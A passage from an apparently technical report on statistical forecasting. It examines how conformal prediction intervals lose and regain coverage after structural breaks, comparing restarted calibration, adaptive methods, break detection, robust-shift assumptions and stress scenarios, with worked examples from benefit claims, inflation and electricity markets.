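
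No method can improve on this rate in general, even if it is given the date of the break. Li's proof uses two error distributions that differ so slightly near their 90% points that they can't be reliably told apart from n observations, so any method will produce intervals of the wrong width for at least one of them. The proven minimum gap is about 16 times smaller than the typical gap of restarted calibration, so another method might still achieve a smaller gap at the same rate.

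The frequency gap can shrink faster, in proportion to 1/n. The simplest form of restarted ACI achieves this rate if the errors have an upper limit. The proof applies the argument for ACI's long-run guarantee from the date of the break. The method's reliability gap doesn't keep shrinking, because steps of constant size keep changing the interval's width. In a simulation with a level shift of two standard deviations, this gap was still 6.5 percentage points after 5,000 forecasts. Li leaves open whether one method could attain both rates. Gui and colleagues' result on strict coverage rules suggests that no method can if the 1/n rate has to hold on every sequence.

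ACI without a restart can be much slower. Theoretical work often uses a step proportional to 1/√T, where T is the planned number of forecasts, and Li proves that the recovery time then grows in proportion to √T. The recovery time of restarted calibration does not depend on T. Suppose an office plans 400 monthly forecasts and ACI uses a step of 1/√400, or 0.05 standard deviations. Each miss then widens the interval by 0.045 standard deviations on each side. If the half-width must grow by two standard deviations after the break, ACI needs at least 45 misses to recover, or at least 89 if the office had planned 1,600 forecasts.

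In the main simulations, ACI used a much larger step of one standard deviation, so it adapted quickly. The table shows reliability gaps in percentage points.

| Method | No break, 10th forecast | No break, 50th forecast | Shift of 5 standard deviations, 10th forecast | Shift of 5 standard deviations, 50th forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted calibration | 9.7 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Restarted ACI | 4.9 | 6.3 | 18.3 | 6.5 |
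| ACI | 6.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Tuned ACI | 1.8 | 1.7 | 80.2 | 8.1 |
| Aggregated ACI | 2.6 | 2.6 | 27.5 | 5.2 |
| Strongly adaptive method | 5.8 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| PID control | 4.9 | 4.5 | 24.2 | 6.3 |
| Calibration on all errors, old and new | 1.1 | 1.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 |

Tuned ACI was the most accurate of the adaptive methods when nothing changed, but by far the least accurate ten forecasts after the break. Restarted calibration was the most accurate after the break, but with monthly data the 50th forecast comes more than four years after the break.

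Restarted ACI had the smallest frequency gap over the first 50 forecasts, 60% to 75% smaller than ACI's in the four simulated breaks. The gain was small in absolute terms. After a shift of two standard deviations, ACI's number of misses in 50 forecasts was off target by 1.6 on average, and restarted ACI's by 0.4. The gain came from the temporarily larger steps. On its own, moving the width to the 90% point of all past errors made ACI slightly worse, because all those errors still came from the old process.

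### The first forecasts after a known date

Knowing the date of a break doesn't protect the first interval after it, because the old errors may be irrelevant and there are no new ones yet. Li's restarted calibration gives infinitely wide intervals until it has two new errors. With two, the interval is finite, but its expected coverage is only 63% if the errors are uniformly distributed. Split conformal prediction with the n+1 correction is safer, but it needs nine new errors, or nine months of monthly data, to give a finite 90% interval.

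She could keep the old width until the new errors arrive, which gives a finite interval but leaves her exposed to the full effect of the break. Knowing the date of the break limits how long this lasts, but to protect the first interval as well, she needs to know something about the size of the change.

Misdating a break by a few forecasts has little effect on coverage over a longer period. Li restarted ACI at different points, from seven forecasts before a shift of five standard deviations to seven after it. Coverage over the next 200 forecasts was about 89.5% for early restarts and fell to 87.4% for a restart seven forecasts late.

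### Nine announced breaks

Li also tested these ideas on nine real changes, taking each date from an official document before looking at any prices. Eight were changes to electricity market rules in Texas, Australia and the US region served by the grid operator PJM. The ninth was a US Federal Reserve decision, for which Li forecast daily changes in the ten-year Treasury yield. The table shows the change in the 90th percentile of the forecast errors, measured in standard deviations of the earlier errors, and the coverage of a static 90% interval in the days after each change.

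| Announced change | Change in error size | Static coverage afterwards | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, five-minute settlement, October 2021 | +2.52 | 51.5% | 400 |
| Federal Reserve decision, March 2022 | +0.60 | 66.0% | 400 |
| Texas, new real-time market design, December 2025 | +0.46 | 76.9% | 117 |
| Australia, market price cap, July 2025 | +0.02 | 89.5% | 275 |
| Texas, second change to reserve pricing, March 2020 | −0.01 | 89.3% | 400 |
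| Texas, offer cap, January 2022 | −0.09 | 88.5% | 400 |
| Texas, first change to reserve pricing, March 2019 | −0.13 | 90.0% | 400 |
| PJM, reserve pricing, October 2022 | −1.29 | 98.0% | 400 |
| Australia, administered price cap, December 2022 | −1.67 | 99.0% | 400 |

Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90% after four of the nine changes, and the intervals were too wide after two. The announcement of a change is therefore weak evidence that coverage will fall. In simulations, restarting ACI did not help when error size increased by up to 1.06 standard deviations, but it clearly helped when the increase was 1.89 or more. Only the Australian reform of 2021 was large enough for a gain to be visible in its data.

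That reform replaced half-hourly settlement of electricity trades with five-minute settlement, but it probably doesn't explain most of the lost coverage. An interval recalibrated on the first 49 days after the reform would have contained at most 45% of the next 351 outcomes. The static interval contained at least 157 of those 351, or 45%, even if it contained all of the first 49. The recalibrated interval was therefore no wider than the static one, so the largest errors hadn't grown in the first seven weeks and the main change must have come later. The 400 days ran until early November 2022 and included the energy price surge that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

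So a forecaster who restarted on the announced date would have calibrated on the wrong regime. Restarted calibration had an average reliability gap of 49 points over the period, compared with 43 for ordinary ACI and 36 for aggregated ACI, the best method.

Restarting calibration too often also makes intervals less accurate. Li restarted it at each of 38 Federal Reserve decisions, most of which changed the errors little. On the tenth trading day after a decision, the reliability gap averaged 12.8 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 for five methods that ignored the dates. If nothing has changed, discarding old errors increases the error in the interval's width by up to a constant times the square root of the full record's length divided by the length since the restart. For a forecaster with 20 years of monthly data who restarted a year ago, that square root is 4.5.

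### Detecting a break on an unknown date

Usually nobody announces the date of a break, so the forecaster has to infer it from her misses. She can react quickly and accept many false alarms, or wait for stronger evidence and use the wrong interval width for longer. Suppose the agency restarts calibration after a fixed number of misses in a row. If misses are independent and forecast errors are normally distributed, the average waiting times until a restart with monthly data are as follows.

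| Misses in a row that trigger a restart | Wait for a false alarm, no break | Delay after a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay after a shift of 2 | Delay after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 9 years | 18 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 92 years | 73 months | 8 months | 4 months |

Restarting after every miss would be unworkable, because a false alarm would come every ten months and recalibration takes nine. Restarting after two misses in a row is a reasonable rule for large shifts. But after a shift of one standard deviation, which cuts coverage to 74%, two consecutive misses take a year and a half to occur on average. These figures also understate how often false alarms happen, since misses in economic series tend to cluster in turbulent periods even without a break.

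*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) uses a more flexible detector. For every possible starting date in the current stretch of data, it compares the number of covered outcomes since that date with the expected number and divides the difference by the square root of the number of outcomes. If the result exceeds a threshold for any starting date, the method starts a new stretch. It checks every date because a spell of too much coverage could otherwise cancel out a later spell of too little. Within each stretch, the method recalibrates at intervals that triple in length each time.

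Liang and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the sum over all forecasts of the expected distance between next-interval coverage and its target. With N breaks in T forecasts, the method's regret grows at most like √((N+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. The method doesn't require the number, dates or sizes of the breaks as inputs. They also prove that no method based on past scores can improve on this rate in the worst case. For gradual drift, they prove matching upper and lower bounds with a term that grows like T^(2/3) if total drift stays fixed. Both results assume that observations are independent and that the forecaster was trained on separate data.

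Knowing the dates would not improve the rate either. If N breaks divide the record into equal regimes, each regime has T/(N+1) observations. If calibration restarts at each break, its errors add up to about √(T/(N+1)) in each regime, or √((N+1)T) in total. Not knowing the dates adds little error in this calculation because the breaks that are hard to detect also lower coverage the least. A break that lowers coverage by g takes about 1/g² observations to detect, so the total loss before detection is about g × 1/g², or 1/g. A break with a very small g might never trigger an alarm, but the loss per forecast is then tiny.

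This is consistent with the impossibility result, because regret is a total over all forecasts. If intervals have almost no coverage in the first period after each of N breaks, those periods add at most N to the total. An office in one of those periods would still have a useless interval.

The rate also omits large constants. The threshold in the proof is 24√(log 4t), where t is the date at which the latest calibration began. Even at the threshold's smallest value, the detector would need almost 1,000 consecutive misses to raise an alarm, or 82 years of monthly data. A practical version would need a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

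Even with perfect detection, frequent breaks leave little time to benefit from recalibration. The typical gap of 0.24/√n averages about 0.48/√L over a regime of L observations. With monthly data, next-interval coverage would be off by about 6 points on average if regimes last five years, and by about 10 points if they last two. An average error of 10 points is no better than that from issuing an unlimited interval every month.

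### Breaks at the end of the record

Forecasters most need to detect breaks near the end of the record, but standard tests for structural breaks are poorly suited to this because little data follows the break. For example, a test might compare average errors before and after a possible break in 300 months of independent data. If the break is in the middle, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.12 standard deviations. If it is three months before the end, the standard error is 0.58, so the break has to be five times as large to be as easy to detect.

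*On the Detection of Structural Breaks* (Hall, Tavlas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why existing tests could not have helped central banks with the inflation that followed the pandemic. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank regarded the initial surge in 2021 as temporary and delayed raising interest rates until 2022. Hall and colleagues propose that, after a major shock, forecasters should take into account that a break may have occurred and repeat the test with each new observation. Their simulations suggest that this would have identified a break in inflation by the end of 2020.

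The proposal is sensible because it reduces the number of dates the test has to consider. But someone has to recognise the relevant shock, which is easier in hindsight. Repeated testing also needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Even evidence of a break doesn't show how large it will become. A forecaster who was convinced in December 2020 that inflation had changed would still have needed to decide whether her interval should reach 4% or 10%.

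### Recomputing old errors

A forecaster who refits her model after a break has another problem, because her calibration errors include those the model made while still learning the new process. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) propose recomputing all recent errors whenever a new observation arrives. They define recovery time as the number of periods until coverage returns to its nominal level.

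Suppose inflation jumps from a steady 2% to a steady 7%, and the forecast is the average of the latest 24 months. The error is 5 points in the first month, 4.8 in the second, and 0.2 in the 24th. After two years the forecast is correct, but the latest 24 errors all come from the transition. Split conformal prediction uses the 23rd smallest of these errors as the half-width, so the interval is 7% ± 4.8 points. If the forecaster instead measures the current model's errors on the latest 24 months, they are close to zero and the interval is narrow.

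For a fair test, each month's error should come from a model fitted without that month. Refitting the model for every month would be slow, but some models allow a shortcut. If the prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend only on the predictors, the error without month i is often the ordinary error divided by 1 − Sᵢᵢ, where Sᵢᵢ is the weight of month i's outcome in its own prediction. For the 24-month average, Sᵢᵢ is 1/24. Jun and Ohn combine this shortcut with ACI, which preserves the long-run coverage guarantee.

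In their tests on simulated and real data, coverage was close to nominal and the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. The shortcut doesn't work for forecasts that come from human judgement or a published consensus, so the agency in the benefit claims example couldn't use it. It also can't help with the first interval after a break, because there is no new data to refit the model to.

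### From observations to calendar time

A forecaster needs the same number of new errors for any series, but the wait depends on how often outcomes arrive. The table assumes a known break date, independent errors and no further break. The gaps in the last three rows come from the approximation 0.24/√n.

| After a restart | Errors needed | Weekly data | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
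| First finite 90% interval | 9 | 2 months | 9 months | 2 years |
| Typical gap of 5 points | 23 | 5 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Typical gap of 3.5 points | 47 | 11 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Typical gap of 2 points | 144 | 3 years | 12 years | 36 years |

Recalibration within a year is realistic for weekly benefit claims. Quarterly economic growth may well go through another break before recalibration is complete. It takes 36 years to get even the first finite interval for elections held every four years.

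Publication delays add to these times. Suppose a statistics office publishes each month's inflation figure in the middle of the following month, and a forecaster issues her range on the first day of the month it covers. If inflation changes at the start of February, she issues the March range before she sees the February figure. She therefore issues two ranges without data from after the break, instead of one, and every delay in the detection table grows by a month. A longer horizon has a larger effect. If she forecasts 12 months ahead, she has already issued the ranges for the first year after the break when it begins.

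Revisions make it harder to recognise a miss. A first figure just outside the interval may move inside it a month later, after ACI has widened the next interval or a detector has raised an alarm. A first figure inside the interval may also move outside it, so that the first sign of a break appears only in the revised data. The forecaster can avoid both problems by waiting for the revised figures, but this adds the revision delay to the publication delay. She can instead define the outcome as the first published figure, as the benefits agency did, and calibrate on first figures too. Her intervals then allow for typical errors in those figures, but a break may also change the size of the revisions.

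## Assumptions that could protect in advance

A forecaster who wants a finite interval to keep its coverage at an unforeseen break has to assume something about the break before it happens. She could assume that the new distribution is close to the old one, that the next regime resembles past ones, or that a model can predict the change. Each assumption restores some kind of guarantee, but how useful that guarantee is depends on how well the data fit the assumption and how wide the interval becomes.

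### A limit on the size of the shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs intervals that keep their coverage under every future distribution within a set distance of the past one. The arithmetic is simplest for total variation distance, and *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) works out that case exactly. If the distance is at most ε, no event's probability changes by more than ε, including the event that the interval contains the outcome. A shift of ε = 0.05 can therefore lower coverage by at most five percentage points, so a forecaster who wants 90% coverage after the shift should issue a 95% interval. If errors follow a bell curve, this widens the interval from ±1.645 to ±1.96 standard deviations, a 19% increase.

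With ε = 0.09 she needs a 99% interval, which takes at least 99 past errors. With ε = 0.10 or more she would need a 100% interval, and if errors have no upper limit, that interval is infinitely wide.

This restriction is severe because, by the same inequality, a static 90% interval keeps more than 80% coverage after any shift with ε below 0.10. The method can therefore protect only against shifts that would have lowered a static interval's coverage by less than ten points. The Bank of England's forecast errors in 2022–25 would have reduced static coverage to about 20% for inflation and 40% for GDP growth, so ε was at least 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. Of the nine announced changes in the previous section, three lowered coverage by more than ten points. In March 2020, the errors in forecasts of unemployment claims barely overlapped with earlier errors, so ε was close to 1.

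Cauchois and colleagues use other distances, which depend on the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. One of them, the chi-squared distance ρ, is half the average squared difference between that ratio and 1. The forecaster then needs an interval whose coverage β under the old distribution satisfies

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − α.

The solution is below 100% for any finite ρ, so a large enough record always gives a finite interval. The table applies both distances to a shift in level when errors follow a bell curve, with half-widths in standard deviations.

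| Shift in level | Half-width that just keeps 90% coverage | Half-width with total variation | Half-width with chi-squared | Past errors needed with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 2.03 | 1.89 | 17 |
| 1 | 2.28 | unlimited | 2.46 | 72 |
| 2 | 3.28 | unlimited | 3.56 | about 2,650 |
| 3 | 4.28 | unlimited | 4.71 | about 405,000 |

The chi-squared intervals are only slightly wider than necessary, but for a shift of two standard deviations the forecaster would need 51 years of weekly data or 221 years of monthly data. Aolaritei and colleagues also point out that such distances exclude any outcome that was impossible under the old distribution. If the old process could never produce an error above 50,000 claims, no finite ρ allows for an error of 3 million.

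Their own method assumes that every outcome may move by up to a fixed amount and that a share ε may move anywhere. The forecaster takes the interval for 1 − α + ε and adds the fixed amount to each side. This can handle large level shifts if she knows their maximum size. If the benefits agency had based that maximum on the gap between normal claims of about 216,000 a week and the 1982 record of 695,000, it would have added 479,000 to its usual ±23,000. Its range for the week to 6 June 2026 would have run from zero to 728,000, which is useless for scheduling staff. In March 2020, a range of this width centred on the latest published count would still have missed the first surge by about 2.5 million claims. Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on collections of images and left its use on sequences of data to future work.

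Nobody can measure ε before the break, because there are no data from the new regime. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the total variation distance as impractical without knowing the two densities, even with data from both regimes. Cauchois and colleagues instead choose ρ based on how much the existing data vary. They find the direction in which errors grow fastest, which could be time, and set ρ so that the interval keeps its coverage on the worst sizeable subset in that direction. They call this approach heuristic. To use it, the agency would have to assume that the next regime will be no worse than the worst long stretch in its record.

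A small ε is plausible if it is read instead as the probability of a break. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that a distribution lies within ε of the old one exactly when it could arise by replacing the outcome, with probability at most ε, by something arbitrary. If next month has a 2% chance of a break, a 92% interval keeps 90% coverage however large the break is. Its half-width is 1.75 standard deviations, hardly more than the 1.73 in the earlier example based on Hamilton's model, where the forecaster also knew the size of the shift. As in that example, the coverage is an average over months with and without a break, and in a month with a break it can be close to zero.

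### Past regimes as a sample

Suppose instead that K past regimes and the next one are exchangeable. The forecaster records the largest error in each past regime. By the rank argument, the next regime's largest error is equally likely to take any of the K+1 ranks, so it is smaller than the largest past error with probability K/(K+1). If her intervals extend by the largest past error on either side of each forecast, they contain every outcome in the next regime, including the first, with the same probability. She therefore needs nine past regimes for 90% confidence and 99 for 99%.

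In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) study a less demanding version of this problem, in which the interval has to contain only one observation from the new group, such as the test score of a child from a classroom that was not in the study. They require *hierarchical exchangeability*, which means that the groups are exchangeable and so are the observations within each group. Each of the K past groups gets a weight of 1/(K+1), shared equally among its errors, and an infinite error gets the remaining 1/(K+1). The half-width is the error at which the running total of weights reaches 90%.

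With nine groups, the past errors have a total weight of exactly 90%, so the half-width is again the largest error on record. With fewer than nine, the interval is unlimited. With 19 groups, the forecaster can leave out the largest errors up to a total weight of 5%, the weight of one group. A regime with a thousand weekly errors has the same total weight as a regime with ten.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, had earlier proposed drawing one observation at random from each group and treating the draws as an ordinary sample. With this method, an interval with separate lower and upper limits needs at least 19 groups for 90% coverage. They also describe a version that averages the groups' distributions and gives a finite interval with any number of groups, but its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without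 limit, so it does not apply to eight groups.

Errors within an economic regime are seldom exchangeable, because forecasts tend to be worst just after a break. The forecaster can avoid this problem by using only the first error from each past regime to set the first interval of the next one. With K past regimes, her confidence still can't exceed K/(K+1).

Few regimes are on record. The NBER, whose committee dates US recessions, counts 33 business cycles from 1854 to 2009, 11 of them after 1945. It has since added the recession of February to April 2020. For influenza, *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence* lists pandemics beginning in 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, along with less certain earlier ones.

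| Past regimes | Number | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| US recessions between 1967, when the weekly claims series begins, and 2019 | 7 | 87.5% |
| US recessions, 1945–2020 | 12 | 92% |
| US recessions, 1854–2020 | 34 | 97% |
| Influenza pandemics, 1889–2009 | 5 | 83% |

In early 2020, the agency could not have guaranteed 90% coverage even if recessions were exchangeable. The next recession had a one in eight chance of producing the largest error so far, so the record error that followed is not evidence against exchangeability. But the rank argument does not limit how far a new record can exceed the old one.

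The longer list of recessions gives higher confidence but makes the assumption less plausible. According to the NBER's dates, contractions averaged 21.6 months between 1854 and 1919 but 10.3 months after 1945, while the average expansion grew from 26.6 to 64.2 months. At the postwar average of one recession every 75 months, a forecaster who used only postwar recessions would need about 620 years to collect 99 of them.

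Pandemics present the same choice. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* reports three to four influenza pandemics per century since 1580, but starts its analysis in 1889, partly because older pandemics are less likely to be relevant today. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19. Adding 1889, 1918 and COVID-19 itself gives nine, just enough for 90% coverage. However, nobody forecast weekly deaths in 1889, so that pandemic provides no forecast errors unless someone can run a modern model on data from the time.

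Pooling data across countries provides many recessions but very few global slumps. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) lists 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, well over the 99 needed for 99% confidence. But many of these countries were in recession together in 2009, and the next global slump will be exchangeable, at best, with earlier global slumps.

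Even with enough regimes, the forecaster doesn't know when the next one will start, so she has to use the wide interval all the time. If the Bank of England had to allow for another error as large as the one in late 2022, its one-year-ahead inflation range would be at least ±8.2 percentage points in every quarter, even though its typical error in 2015–19 was 0.6 points.

Two recent papers extend the approach. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) uses past groups to construct a set of distributions that should contain the next group's distribution at a stated rate. In principle, a forecaster could use this method to estimate the size of a plausible shift instead of guessing it, but the estimate again depends on comparable past groups. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers new groups from which the forecaster already has some observations, so it could help from the second month of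 a regime, but not in the first.

### Predicting the change

Some changes follow a timetable. Electricity demand behaves differently by day and by night, and traffic differs between rush hour and the rest of the day. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, use such patterns to widen the interval before the change. Their method works as follows:

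1. A model estimates the probability that the next period belongs to each of a few states, such as day and night.
2. Each state has its own past errors and its own working miss rate, which together give an interval for that state.
3. The published interval combines the intervals of the most probable states, taking as many as it needs for their probabilities to add up to 90%.
4. After the outcome, the method applies the ACI update to one state's working miss rate, choosing the state at random according to the estimated probabilities.

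Sun and Yu prove that average coverage approaches 90% even if the model often predicts the wrong state, as long as the states and the predictions occur with stable frequencies. They also show that the method adapts faster than ACI when a predicted change of state coincides with a real one, because the new state already has its own working miss rate. They tested it on three simulated series, hourly traffic and electricity data, and the movements of dancing honey bees. Each test covered 60 to 300 periods.

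| Data | Coverage, ACI | Coverage, predicted states | Average width, ACI | Average width, predicted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy measurements | 89.8% | 90.2% | 3.85 | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 90.5% | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| Simulated system with three states | 89.9% | 95.0% | 6.40 | 2.45 |
| Traffic | 90.0% | 92.4% | 27.81 | 7.92 |
| Electricity | 89.8% | 91.2% | 45.74 | 139.75 |
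| Honey bees | 86.3% | 92.6% | 4.79 | 0.79 |

Sun and Yu describe their method's coverage as significantly better, but they count anything below 90% as a failure, and ACI was within one point of 90% on five of the six datasets. Their method has a clearer advantage in width, since its intervals were narrower on five datasets and less than half as wide on three of them. On the electricity dataset they were about three times as wide, although widths there varied so much between series that the averages mean little.

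In another test on the simulated data, Sun and Yu gave the method the true states and then corrupted half of them. Average coverage changed by less than 0.2 points, while the intervals became 4% to 11% wider. Good average coverage therefore seems to come mostly from the ACI update rather than from predicting the state. The averages don't show how often the intervals contained the true value in the first period after a change, when a correct prediction should help most.

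For economic data, the method would need a model that predicts recessions. Hamilton estimated that an expansion continues into the next quarter 95% of the time. A model based only on this estimate would put the chance of a recession in the next quarter at 5%, and the published interval would leave out the recession state. The interval would include it only if the model raised that chance above 10% in time.

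Professional forecasters have rarely predicted recessions. An and colleagues defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and checked whether the average private-sector forecast had predicted a fall.

| Date of the forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
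| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

When forecasters predicted growth in April of the year before, a recession followed in 148 of 1,293 cases, or 11.4%. Recessions occurred in 11.7% of all cases, so a forecast of growth provided almost no reassurance. Forecasters lowered their growth forecasts between that April and October before 134 of the 153 recessions, but the October forecasts were still 4.8 percentage points too high on average. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were about as poor.

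An and colleagues found the same slow adjustment before booms, and excluding recessions that followed currency or debt crises made little difference. They take this as some support for the view that forecasters lack the information, rather than the incentive, to predict downturns. Forecasters did somewhat better from the Great Recession on. By April of the recession year, they had predicted 59 of the 83 recessions in this later period, compared with 25 of the 70 earlier ones.

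In a later tally, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that the IMF had predicted fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. An and colleagues' figures imply slightly more than half at that point. The difference may be due to the choice of countries, since Brigden included economies as small as Nauru's.

Sun and Yu acknowledge that their method adapts more slowly when changes of state are frequent or unpredictable, because each state needs enough observations of its own. Recessions are hard to predict and provide few observations. Even with perfect warning of a recession, the forecaster would know only to use her errors from past recessions, and the agency had none from a recession like that of 2020.

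### Natural limits and stress scenarios

Some limits hold without any assumption about the process that generates the data. A vote share must lie between 0 and 100%, which is too wide a range to help, but legal limits can be more useful. If the law caps weekly benefits at $500, the agency knows that no claimant will receive more while the cap is in force, whatever happens to the economy. A legal limit can still change in a crisis, as when the government added to benefits in 2020.

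Planners can also prepare for a severe case without stating how likely it is. US banking supervisors do this every year. In early February 2020, the Federal Reserve (2020) published a scenario for testing large banks in which unemployment rose by 6.5 percentage points to 10%, and stressed that it was not a forecast. Actual unemployment reached 14.7% that April, exceeding the level in the scenario.

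The scenario failed as an upper limit on unemployment within three months. But its purpose was to test whether banks had enough capital, so the Federal Reserve examined three harsher scenarios. Its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) reports the results. A bank's capital ratio is its own funds divided by its risk-weighted assets.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in GDP | Lowest capital ratio, all banks together | Lowest ratio, bank at the 25th percentile |
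|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, February 2020 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Quick recovery | 19.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Slow recovery | 15.6% | 13.8% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Second wave of infections | 16.0% | 12.4% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Peak unemployment almost doubled between the first two scenarios, yet the overall capital ratio fell by only 0.4 points. Enough capital for the original scenario was therefore nearly enough for a much worse one, as long as the recovery was quick. A slow recovery did more damage and would have brought several banks close to their minimum ratios. The Federal Reserve stopped large banks from buying back their own shares and limited their dividends.

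Planning for a scenario thus has an advantage over judging a range only by hits and misses, because the plan can still work when the outcome falls outside the scenario. The benefits office could ask whether it would still pay claims on time if they rose to 1 million in a week, and then try 3 million. If the same emergency staffing contract were enough for both, the exact limit would matter little. However, someone has to choose the scenarios, and may choose ones that are too mild. The Federal Reserve (2026) again set peak unemployment at 10% in its latest severe scenario, well below the actual rate in April 2020.

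### Knightian and Bayesian views

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. On a Knightian view, an unforeseen break is a case of uncertainty, because earlier breaks are too few and too different from one another for a forecaster to estimate how often they happen. If she publishes a 90% interval that allows for breaks, readers may trust it as they would a margin of error from a random sample. Knightians would rather give the ordinary interval, state that it assumes no break, and use scenarios to describe what could happen if there is one.

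Bayesians reply that nobody can avoid a judgement about breaks. Anyone who says an interval has a 90% chance of containing next month's outcome implicitly assumes that the probability of a break large enough to make it miss is at most 10%. Leaving breaks out of the calculation amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate. On de Finetti's view, treating past regimes as exchangeable is also such a judgement. An office that refuses to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for a break.

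A rough probability is often enough for that decision. Suppose an emergency staffing contract costs $20,000 a year and would save $1 million in a surge of claims. It is worth buying on average if the annual chance of a surge is above 2%. The United States had 12 recessions between 1945 and 2020, a rate of about 16 per century, and the world has had three to four influenza pandemics per century. If either kind of event would cause a surge, almost any reasonable prior (the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence) would be above 2%, so the office does not have to settle whether the chance is 10% or 20%.

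Researchers already estimate such probabilities for pandemics. Like insurers, *Pandemic risk* assigns each level of severity an annual probability that a pandemic will exceed it. An annual probability of 1% means one such pandemic per century on average. It bases its estimates on historical influenza pandemics, which it classes as moderate or severe, with 1918 among the severe ones. *Global health 2050* describes a more elaborate approach, in which researchers combined historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics.

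The Knightian objection is stronger when a record contains only one change. In the earlier example, the series left its first regime once in 200 months, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 29% for the annual chance of leaving. This range extends far below and far above 2%, so the decision about the contract would depend mainly on the office's prior.

The size of a break is even harder to estimate. Suppose every break moves the outcome by at least one standard deviation, and the chance that the move exceeds x standard deviations is 1/xᵃ. To contain 90% of breaks, an interval must allow for a move of 10 standard deviations if a is 1, but only 3.2 if a is 2. To contain 99%, it must allow for 100 if a is 1 and 10 if a is 2. With eight past breaks, the standard error of an estimate of a is about 35% of the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 would be compatible with both 1 and 2. A Bayesian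 forecaster can average over the two values, but the width of her interval would depend heavily on how much weight she gave each before looking at the data.
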